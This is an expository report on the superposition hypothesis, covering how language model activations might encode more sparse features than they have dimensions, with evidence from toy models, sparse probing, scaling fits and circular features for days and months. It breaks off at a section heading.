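# Superposition and the view of language model activations as projections of a larger set of features

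## Activations, features and the superposition hypothesis

A language model computes with long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, study what those numbers represent. According to the superposition hypothesis, each list represents far more properties of the text than it has entries, because the properties share the entries. If the hypothesis holds, the numbers researchers can measure are a compressed version of a much longer list, whose entries are mostly zero at any one moment.

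### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A standard layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector that came in:

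new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Everything one layer passes to a later one goes through the stream, which does no processing of its own. Apart from a normalisation step, every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back through another.

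An activation, written h below, is the vector of m numbers that a layer produces at one token position. The model's designers fix the width m in advance. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists the width of the residual stream as 768 in GPT-2 small, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3. A single MLP typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 units per dimension have therefore already written to the stream, and about 100 more have yet to read from it. This count is a reason to suspect that many signals share the stream's dimensions, although units are not properties of the text and many of them could carry the same information.

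### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Interpreting an activation one coordinate at a time makes more sense in some parts of a language model than in others. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each coordinate separately, so the coordinate axes differ from all other directions. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they call its coordinates neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating it, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

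Even where neurons exist, many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that changing the neuron's value affects the model's behaviour with respect to each of those things. Some neurons do respond to only one thing, especially in image models, where some respond only to curves or to dog snouts, but such neurons appear to be rare in large language models.

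Superposition offers an explanation for why some neurons respond to several properties. If a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, there are too few neurons for each property to have its own, so some must help represent several. To evaluate this explanation, we first need to be clear about what the properties are.

### What counts as a feature

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that gave the hypothesis its present form, found "feature" hard to define and offered three working definitions:

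- A feature is any function of the input. This lets in too much. "Cat" and "car" would be features, but so would "cat plus car", which looks more like a mixture of two features than a feature in its own right.
- A feature is a property of the input that people can understand. This shuts out too much. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, may rely on some chemical regularity that no chemist has yet described.
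- A feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

Elhage and colleagues wrote with the large-network definition in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular and said they were not overly attached to it. It is also hard to apply, since nobody has the larger network to examine. Theorists have tended to use the permissive definition instead. For example, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, which exists whether or not any model represents it. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric structure in the model's activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression.

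We use "feature" below to mean a property of the input that the network represents. A feature has a numerical value on each input, and that value is usually zero because most inputs don't have the property. For example, most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis concerns the form in which a network represents its features. It holds that each feature has a fixed direction in activation space and that the contributions of different features add up. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate the idea with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The activation for that headline would be a sum of a tennis direction, a direction for each player, a direction for events in England, a direction for decisive victories and so on, with each direction multiplied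 by the value of its feature. In symbols:

h = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₙwₙ = Wz

Here n is the number of features, and the feature vector z lists their values on one input. The number of active (non-zero) features on that input is k. The vector wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the dictionary W is the m × n matrix whose columns are these directions. For real networks, we would add a small remainder e to the right-hand side.

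Under the hypothesis, only the map from the feature values to the activation is linear. The network may still take many nonlinear steps to work out that a headline is about tennis. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect this linear map. A layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. Garg and colleagues object that this conflates the claim that features add up linearly in the activation with the stronger claim that a linear map can read them out again.

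Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that some concepts have linear representations in language models, from a strong claim, that all do. The weak claim has good support. Linear classifiers trained on activations detect a wide range of concepts, and adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. Barez and colleagues cite several counterexamples to the strong claim, including the finding by Engels and colleagues that the months of the year are arranged in a circle. The circle is not a clear counterexample, however, because a circle can also form when each month has its own direction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network in which this happened, with the twelve directions following the pattern in which the months occur together in text.

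The sources use different notation. Like this report, Elhage and colleagues use n for the number of features and m for the number of dimensions, but they call the feature vector x. Prieto and colleagues also use m for the number of dimensions, but use d for the number of features. Garg and colleagues use m for the number of features and d for the number of dimensions, as do Barez and colleagues, so "m is much larger than d" in their papers means the same as "n is much larger than m" here.

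The word "projection" is also easy to misread. When interpretability researchers say that an activation is a projection of the features, they mean only that a linear map has carried a long vector to a shorter one. In linear algebra textbooks, a projection maps a space to itself, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. W does not fit that definition, because it takes n numbers and returns m, and when n and m differ it cannot be applied twice. The textbook sense does occur in the same literature. Prieto and colleagues, for example, correctly use "projector" for the square matrix WᵀW in one of their linear models.

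### Two definitions of superposition

The superposition hypothesis adds to the linear picture the claim that the number of features, n, is larger than the number of dimensions, m, and probably much larger. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse enough. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

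Elhage and colleagues define a linear representation as exhibiting superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. WᵀW is the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of wᵢ and wⱼ. Its rank cannot exceed m, so it has no inverse whenever n exceeds m.

Taken literally, this definition wrongly includes one case. One of the models in the same paper has 20 features and 5 dimensions. It represents the five most important features in one dimension each and does not represent the other fifteen. No features overlap, so the paper treats the model as free of superposition. But the fifteen unrepresented features have zero columns in W, so WᵀW has no inverse. The definition works if it is applied only to the features that the network represents.

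Prieto and colleagues instead say that a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with (not be orthogonal to) the direction of some other feature in the set. There must also be a decoder, a function from activations back to feature values, that recovers each feature to within a tolerance ε, meaning that it explains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the feature's variance.

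Each definition includes cases that the other excludes. If two features lie in a plane with their directions 60 degrees apart, the directions overlap and a linear map recovers both values exactly, so Prieto and colleagues would count this as superposition. But WᵀW is invertible, so the invertibility test excludes this case, which has no more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that adopts the overlap-and-recovery definition, notes that it can hold for a set of features no larger than the width. The opposite happens when two features share a single dimension and point the same way, so that h = z₁ + z₂. WᵀW has no inverse, which makes this superposition by the invertibility test, but the values can't be recovered because either feature could be responsible when h equals 1. If each feature is 0 or 1, independently and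 with the same probability, no decoder can explain more than half of the variance of either.

Below, superposition means the representation of more features than dimensions along overlapping directions, whether or not the feature values can be recovered from an activation. This is closer to the usage of Elhage and colleagues than a definition that requires recovery. Whether the values are recoverable is in dispute, and it seems better not to settle that by definition. Requiring recovery does have some merit, since a feature that nothing can read back is of little use to the network.

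On either definition, a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues show why with an example small enough to do by hand. Take two features and two neurons, and give each feature its own neuron, so that h = (z₁, z₂). Now rotate the two directions by 45 degrees:

h = ( (z₁ − z₂)/√2 , (z₁ + z₂)/√2 )

Both neurons now respond to both features, so an experimenter who looked at them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, WᵀW is still the identity matrix, and rotating back returns z₁ and z₂ exactly. The mixing comes entirely from the choice of axes. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways, even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

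### How many directions fit

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another, so superposition would be impossible if it required right angles. Suppose instead that the inner product of two unit vectors can be anywhere from −ε to ε. The inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so ε = 0.1 allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees. With this small tolerance, the number of available directions grows exponentially with m, a discovery that *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits to Kainen and Kůrková in 1993.

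The argument uses random vectors whose m coordinates are each set to +1/√m or −1/√m by a coin flip, so every vector has length one. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of m terms, each +1/m or −1/m. These mostly cancel, leaving something of the order of 1/√m, which is about 0.016 when m is 4,096. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent terms falls far from its average, shows that the inner product exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). A set of n vectors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds ε is less than n²·exp(−mε²/2). This probability is below one as long as n is no larger than exp(mε²/4), so a set of n nearly orthogonal directions must exist. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) gives the full proof, with a slightly more cautious constant.

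At ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees about 20 trillion directions at the width of GPT-3, about 28,000 at 4,096 dimensions, and only six at 768 dimensions. The last figure is far too low, since 768 dimensions already allow 768 exactly orthogonal directions. The formula gives only a lower limit, and Luisto notes that standard results of this type give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. Loosening the tolerance to 0.2 raises the guarantee at 768 dimensions to roughly 2,200. The number of possible directions does grow exponentially with width, but how much room this creates depends heavily on how much overlap one accepts.

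When feature directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up a false signal, called interference, from other active features. Suppose two features are active, so that h = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂, and one reads the first by taking the inner product of h with the unit vector w₁. The result is z₁ + z₂(w₁ · w₂). The second term is the interference, and every further active feature can add to it. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, therefore warns against inferring too much from the exponential count of available directions, which does not show that a trained model uses them or that anything could read them when many are active at once.

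### Precursors

The ideas behind the superposition hypothesis are older than transformers. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field developed sparse coding, which describes an image as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing from the 2000s, is about recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than the vector has entries.

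The closest precursor in work on language is *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). In it, Arora, Li and colleagues studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word. To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained new vectors. With ten pairs, the invented words' vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

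Arora and colleagues then used sparse coding to look for the senses themselves. They found about 2,000 recurring directions (n) in 300-dimensional vectors (m = 300) and allowed each word at most five of them (k ≤ 5). Four of the five directions for "tie" lay near words for clothing, league seasons, drawn matches and electrical wiring. They attributed the fifth, which lay near words for opera singers, to a mistake by the algorithm. Allowing more than five directions per word revealed some further senses but also added many directions that matched no sense.

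## The argument from superposition to the projection model

Superposition is a claim about how many features a network represents. The projection model is a claim about the form of its activations: h = Wz + e, where the dictionary W has more columns than rows, the feature vector z is mostly zeros, and the remainder e is small. Getting from one claim to the other takes an argument with four premises:

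1. More features than dimensions: at a given layer, the network represents n features in m dimensions, and n is larger than m.
2. Additivity: each active feature contributes a vector along its own direction, and the activation is the sum of these contributions.
3. Sparsity: only a few features are active on any one input.
4. Fixed directions: a feature has the same direction on every input.

If features add together and each has a fixed direction, an activation can be written as Wz, the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. W has more columns than rows because there are more features than dimensions, and most entries of z are zero because the features are sparse.

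Only the claim about the number of features is specific to the superposition hypothesis. Additivity and fixed directions come from the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues treat as a separate property that a network could have without superposition. Sparsity is an assumption about the world that they built into their synthetic data.

The four premises still do not guarantee that e is small. As Shi and colleagues note, a claim that particular features are in superposition requires only that those features are linear, and other concepts in the same network may have some other form. For example, a layer with 4,096 dimensions could represent 10,000 features along directions but carry half of its variance in some nonlinear format. The layer would be in superposition, but the projection model would describe only half of its variance. The full conclusion requires additivity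 to cover nearly everything in the activation.

### A small network that simulates a larger one

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the equation with an imaginary, much larger network that has one neuron for every feature. Each neuron is inactive on most inputs, and no feature interferes with any other. The network's activation vector is the feature vector z. They suggest that the networks we observe are noisily simulating such larger, sparser networks, where the noise is the interference between overlapping directions.

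In the experiments with small networks, part of the larger network exists, because the experimenters generate z and train a small network to compress it into h and then reconstruct it. For a language model, nobody generates z, and it isn't stored anywhere in the computer. This leaves open whether the larger network is a fact about the model or just a useful way to describe it.

One could read the projection model as a prediction about training. If a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, then z contains the activations those neurons would have if someone trained that network. This prediction could be false, and some evidence already suggests that it is too simple. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found that some features gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, while others split into finer ones. A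 small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. If features keep splitting as models grow, there is no single larger network to simulate, and the contents of z depend on the size of the network one imagines.

The more modest reading is that the larger network is a description of the smaller one. The description is good to the extent that h is close to Wz and the later layers behave as if they had received z. This reading seems safer for language models because it does not depend on a counterfactual training run and allows the description to be accurate in some layers and poor in others.

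On either reading, a network that simulates a larger one has to compute with features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of more features than they had hidden neurons, and found neurons that each helped to compute several outputs. A conventional circuit would need two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. Shi and colleagues later described a network with 50 neurons that appeared to apply the ReLU function to 100 features, and did better than a network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the training target unintentionally included a linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got a network to share neurons between features on the task without the mixture,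 but only by replacing squared error with a loss that punishes large errors more heavily. In their solution, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons.

There are also theoretical limits on what the simulated network can be. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with width, so a layer can store a very large number of sparse features. Computing new features takes more resources. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that must be able to produce any requested list of ANDs, where each AND is a yes-or-no feature that is active when two given features both are. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter, a network of width m can handle lists of length at most of the order of m²/log m. This is because such a network has on the order of m² parameters, which must hold enough information to specify which list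 it computes. The bound applies to families of functions, so a particular function may need much less. Even so, a small network cannot simulate every larger network whose features it has room to store.

### When the equation is empty

Any set of recorded activations can satisfy h = Wz + e. A researcher who records N activations, where N is larger than m, can use the activations themselves as the columns of W. For the i-th activation, z has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The equation then holds exactly, with e = 0. There are more directions than dimensions, the contributions add, one feature is active at a time, and the directions never change. All four premises can therefore hold on the recorded data without the researcher learning anything about the network.

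The trick works because the "features" are properties such as "this is the seventeenth recorded input". If any function of the input can be a feature, these properties can be too. Elhage and colleagues make the related point that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. They add that even a representation built to be nonlinear can be redescribed as a linear one with more exotic features.

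The equation is a substantive claim only if W and z are restricted. The most basic restriction is that there must be far fewer directions than recorded activations. If 20,000 directions have to represent a million activations, each direction must be used for many inputs, and we can meaningfully ask whether those inputs have anything in common.

The number of directions active at once, k, must also be well below m. Having a small total number of directions is not enough, because any m linearly independent directions can reproduce every possible activation exactly. Such a basis is as uninformative as the list of recorded activations, but for the opposite reason, since it has few directions and typically uses all of them on every input.

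The dictionary must also work on inputs that weren't used to choose it, and the list of recorded activations does this badly. Suppose a million recorded activations and one new activation all point in random directions in 768 dimensions. The recorded activation closest to the new one will typically have a cosine of about 0.18 with it, which accounts for about 3 percent of the new activation's squared length. Real activations are far from random, so a stored list would do better than this on real text, but a dictionary of actual features should do better still with far fewer directions.

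Finally, interventions can test whether wᵢ is the direction of a feature. If it is, adding a multiple of wᵢ to the activation should affect the model's output in the same way as a higher value of that feature, on many different inputs. This test matters because a property can be readable from an activation without the network using it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random one-layer networks already make the AND of every pair of their inputs readable by a linear map. Those networks were not trained to compute ANDs, so a successful reading is weak evidence that a trained network relies on the property.

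### Do networks represent more features than dimensions?

The cleanest evidence comes from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The smallest has five features of differing importance and two dimensions. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network uses a matrix W to compress the five values into two numbers, h, and is trained to reconstruct the original values as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of learned offsets. Errors on more important features add more to the training loss.

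When the features are almost always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each, at right angles, and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs. The features in each pair point in opposite directions, and the two pairs are at right angles to each other. At 90 percent sparsity, it represents all five in directions that form a regular pentagon.

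The ReLU makes opposite pairs attractive because when one member is active, the reading for the other is negative, and the ReLU turns it into the correct answer, zero. Errors occur only when both are active. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature with value 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. A negative offset can remove this false signal, but it also shrinks the true signal, and small values may vanish entirely. This trade-off is worthwhile when features are sparse, because fewer inputs then activate several features at once. Two or more of the five features are active on 26 percent of inputs at 80 percent sparsity, but on only 8 percent at 90 percent sparsity. Without the ReLU, the network never represents more features than it has dimensions at any level of sparsity, because negative interference then increases the error as much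 as positive interference does.

A network can use superposition and still leave some features unrepresented. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) showed this in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* with a larger version of the experiment. They gave the toy network 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at once, and varied its width. The number of represented features always exceeded the width. But in narrow networks, many features had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them from the rest. The network represented all 10,000 only above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features multiplied by a logarithmic factor. When some features occur more often than others, the critical width rises and the rarer features are more likely to be left out.

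These experiments show that trained networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. They are weaker evidence about language models, because the experimenters chose the features, made them sparse and trained the network to reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

Gurnee and colleagues made an early attempt to find superposition in real language models. They studied seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and looked for more than 100 features in the neurons of the MLP layers. Their method, sparse probing, trains a linear classifier to detect a feature using only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the feature may have a dedicated neuron, but if the classifier needs several, the feature may be spread across them.

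Some of the features were compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron. Pairs are also very sparse, because only one can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that distinguished a compound almost perfectly from other pairs that shared one of its words. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. For "social security", three such neurons all responded to the compound but differed in which unrelated phrases they responded to, so adding their activations separated it almost perfectly from all the other token combinations observed.

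This looks very much like superposition, and Gurnee and colleagues believed it was the first example in a real language model. They also found that neurons in early layers tended to have large input weights and strongly negative offsets, as an idealised model of superposition predicts. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the experiment did not try to count the features in a layer and show that there were more of them than neurons.

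Gurnee and colleagues also describe a general ambiguity in the method. A property like "living female soccer player" might need three neurons only because the network represents it as a combination of "living", "female" and "plays soccer", with one neuron for each. A probe would then fail with one neuron and succeed with three, as it would under superposition. Checking which neurons are active together can rule out some alternatives, such as a general "athlete" feature made of separate neurons for each sport, but it can't rule out this kind of combination.

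Further evidence comes from how performance improves with width. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) returned to the toy network and used the optimiser to control how much superposition it had. With little superposition, the error came mostly from features the network had dropped, so the rate of improvement with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the error was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, across a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because the error from interference is proportional to the squared inner product between two feature directions, which is typically about 1/m when many directions are packed into m dimensions.

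Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m raised to some power, and found a power of 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to the power of 1 expected under strong superposition. With little superposition, their toy network would give a power near zero for the token frequencies found in real text.

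The fit is a reason to take superposition seriously as an explanation of scaling, but it is little evidence of how many features a model contains. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the language-model head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for every token. That matrix has tens of thousands of rows and at most a few thousand dimensions, so its rows must overlap regardless of what the model has learned. Random rows would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m. The model's loss depends on both width and depth, which usually grow together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the losses due to width and depth should shrink at similar rates, but they did not measure the two separately.

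Polysemantic neurons, which first prompted the hypothesis, also have a rival explanation, because they can arise even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues summarise the mechanism that Lecomte and colleagues found. The random initial weights may make the same neuron the best available starting point for two features, and training then strengthens both connections. A penalty that favours sparse activity, or noise in the activations, can keep this arrangement in place. In such a network, polysemantic neurons result from chance at initialisation, not from a shortage of dimensions.

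Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in language models comes from such accidents and how much from a shortage of dimensions. Researchers could settle this for a given layer by counting its features. If they found more than m, each with its own direction and each passing the tests for new inputs and interventions, accidental mixing could not explain the result. The main way researchers have tried to make this count is with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time.

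### Features that need more than one direction

Under the additivity premise, each feature has a single direction and a single number. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that do not fit this pattern. They grouped similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then examined the shape of the activations within each group. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

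A set of points in a plane can be described without a two-dimensional feature if it splits into simpler parts. For example, latitude and longitude might be two independent features, and dog breeds might be many features of which only one is active at a time. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either of these ways. Real data never meet this definition exactly, so the researchers used two scores for how close a group comes to splitting. The circles scored well, ranking 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on the combined measure.

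They then tested whether models use the circles. They asked 49 questions about days, such as what day comes two days after Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers also moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day or month and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day or month. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, so the presence of a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

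Some representations are curved in other ways. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues in which a model doing a counting task represented a quantity along a curve in a low-dimensional space. A sparse autoencoder learned directions that split this curve into discrete pieces.

A circle still fits the equation h = Wz. Its plane is the span of two directions, and any point on the circle is cos θ times one plus sin θ times the other. But the two corresponding columns of W have no separate meaning, since any other pair of perpendicular directions in the plane would work equally well. Engels and colleagues therefore propose a version of the superposition hypothesis in which each feature has a small subspace instead of a direction. The activation is still a sum, h = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + …, but each zᵢ is now a short list of numbers and each Vᵢ is a matrix with a few columns. The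 hypothesis still requires that few features are active and that different subspaces are nearly orthogonal. Engels and colleagues regard these features as linear because each one stays within a small linear subspace.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same model and add that a feature's subspace can have more dimensions than the feature itself. For example, one number, the angle, gives a position on a circle, but the circle itself spans two dimensions. A curve with more bends may span more. The subspace version can therefore include curved features, if each curve fits into a small enough subspace.

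Representing a circle with single directions can take many of them. If only one direction may be active at a time, its value cannot be negative, and the error may be at most 10 percent of the circle's radius, then each direction covers an arc of about 11.5 degrees and the circle needs 32 directions. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number. If two directions may be active at once and negative values are allowed, two directions represent the circle with no error. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this result, and found that in Mistral 7B a sparse autoencoder had spread its representation of the months over many latents. Counting such latents as features would exaggerate n and so overstate the evidence that there are more features than dimensions.

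Prieto and colleagues question whether circles require multi-dimensional features. They found a circle of months in a network that compressed lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text, so each month was a separate feature by construction. The circle reflects how often the months appear together, and it formed even when the network had 1,000 dimensions available. Seasonal words also lined up with the months, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

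A smaller experiment shows that this depends on compression. Prieto and colleagues gave a network twelve features whose correlations followed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs like those in the five-feature experiment. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Prieto and colleagues explain how a circle can arise from one-dimensional features, while the interventions of Engels and colleagues test how a model uses a circle. Another experiment by Engels and colleagues is harder to explain with a separate feature for each day. In Mistral, the activation for "very early on Tuesday" was closer to Monday than the activation for "very late on Tuesday", as though position on the circle represented continuous time. Prieto and colleagues also accept that correlations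 do not explain every such structure, and they distinguish features that represent whether something is present from features that represent a value.

It is unclear how common irreducible features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and could not tell whether this was because few exist, because others have more than two dimensions, or because their method missed them. For now, the evidence favours stating additivity in terms of small subspaces, with single directions as the simplest case.

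### Rare features, dense features and correlated features

The sparsity premise in the projection model is that few features are active together, which is a stronger claim than that each feature is rare. The number active together depends on n, the total number of features, as well as on how rare each one is. If a layer represents a million features and each is active on one token in a thousand, then 1,000 features are active on an average token. In a layer with 768 dimensions, that is more active features than dimensions. The observation that most tokens have nothing to do with a given person or topic supports only the claim that each feature is rare. An argument for sparsity also needs an upper limit on n, which nobody has established for a language model.

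Some features are always active. Every token has a position in the text, for example, and GPT-2 adds a learned vector for that position to the activation before the first layer. Engels and colleagues cite work by Yedidia showing that these vectors form a helix, so position in GPT-2 is also multi-dimensional. Other features are rare overall but dense within a document. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active on most tokens of French text and few tokens of other text. A few dense features do little harm to the projection model, because we can give them their own columns and require only the rest to be sparse. If many features were dense, z would no longer be mostly zeros, and the model would lose the property that distinguishes it from an ordinary change of basis.

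Correlation between features causes two problems. The first is that the number of active features varies more from one input to the next. Suppose there are 100,000 features, each active on one token in 2,000, so that 50 are active on average. If they are independent, the number active has a standard deviation of about 7. If they switch on and off in groups of ten, the average is still 50 but the standard deviation rises to about 22. Tokens with 90 active features would then be fairly common, and a readout designed for 50 would have to work on them too.

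The second is that correlation between features changes the effect of overlap. In the five-feature experiment, interference is noise that the ReLU has to remove. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can also carry information. When two features usually occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, so overlapping directions help the network reconstruct both. In the extreme case, where the n feature values vary in at most m independent ways, a linear map can recover all of them exactly, even if they aren't sparse. For example, twelve features that are fixed linear combinations of two quantities fit into two dimensions without loss.

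That case satisfies the equation with n larger than m, but it is unclear whether there are really twelve features or only two. Real text lies somewhere in between, since much of the variation in which words appear together follows a modest number of broad patterns. Prieto and colleagues found that networks relied more on these patterns when they had few dimensions or when their training penalised large weights. In those cases, the directions of related words clustered together. Such clusters are compatible with h = Wz, but they conflict with the further assumption, used in many arguments about recovery, that directions are nearly orthogonal.

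### Fixed directions and features that form over several layers

If W could change from one input to the next, a single feature with a freely chosen direction could reproduce any activation, and the projection model would explain no more than a list of the recorded activations. The premise that directions are fixed also implies that a direction found on one kind of text should work on another. It rules out a network that represents tennis along one direction in news reports and along an unrelated direction in novels, unless we count these as two features.

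Engels and colleagues tested something close to this. Their sparse autoencoder for Mistral's eighth layer had learned the plane of the weekday circle without being trained on the calendar questions. They used this plane to intervene while the model answered those questions. They then subtracted the score of the answer for the substituted day from the score of the original answer, so a lower number means a more successful intervention. The average was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted to the questions themselves, so much the same plane worked for both kinds of input. This supports fixed directions for one unusually regular feature, but it is only weak evidence about the thousands of others a layer may represent.

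The premise applies to one layer at a time, because each layer has its own dictionary. Neighbouring layers can share directions, since each layer adds to the same residual stream. When Engels and colleagues applied the autoencoder's plane two layers earlier, in layer 6, the intervention still worked, averaging −2.32. The plane they had fitted to the calendar questions in layer 8 failed in layer 6, averaging close to zero. How stable a direction seems across layers can therefore depend on the method used to find it.

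Some features are not fully formed in the early layers. When a transformer reads "social security", the activation at "security" has no information about the previous word until attention brings it over. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for such compounds in the layers just after the first in one Pythia model. More abstract features may take many layers to build. Halfway through, such a feature might appear in the equation as a small value along its final direction, which would fit the projection model well. It might instead have a different direction at that point, or consist of several simpler features that the network has not yet combined.

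A dictionary fitted to a single layer cannot distinguish these cases. Gurnee and colleagues note that sparse probes miss features built up over several layers, and Shi and colleagues note the same limitation in dictionaries. Some researchers therefore fit one dictionary to several layers at once. The equation h = Wz + e may hold at every layer even though no single column of any layer's W corresponds to a feature that is still forming.

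## What is lost when many features are compressed into few dimensions

When a layer has more features than dimensions, the activation h = Wz does not determine the feature vector z, even if the remainder e is zero and researchers know the dictionary W exactly. How much this matters depends on which feature vectors occur in practice and on the readout, the procedure that computes feature values from an activation.

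### Why h = Wz has no inverse

Each entry of h gives one linear equation in the n unknown feature values. An activation therefore supplies m equations, which is too few to fix n values. The null space of W makes this precise. It consists of all vectors v with Wv = 0, and its dimension is n minus the rank of W. The rank cannot exceed m, so the null space has at least n − m dimensions. Adding a null-space vector to z leaves the activation unchanged:

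W(z + v) = Wz + Wv = Wz

Each activation therefore corresponds to infinitely many feature vectors. If 10,000 features share 4,096 dimensions, the feature values can change in at least 5,904 independent ways without changing h. Spreading the directions more evenly changes which feature vectors produce the same activation, but it cannot shrink the null space below n − m dimensions.

A network can preserve all the information in its features even when W has a null space, because the feature vectors that W maps to the same activation may never both occur. Take two features in one dimension, with h = z₁ + 2z₂. The null space contains (2, −1), so W has no inverse. But if each feature is either 0 or 1, the four possible inputs give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so h identifies the input. Adding weights of 4, 8 and so on would fit any number of yes-or-no features into a single number, although each added feature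 would double the precision needed to read it. Shi and colleagues point out that a finite width limits how many inputs a layer can distinguish only if its precision is also limited.

### Three directions in a plane

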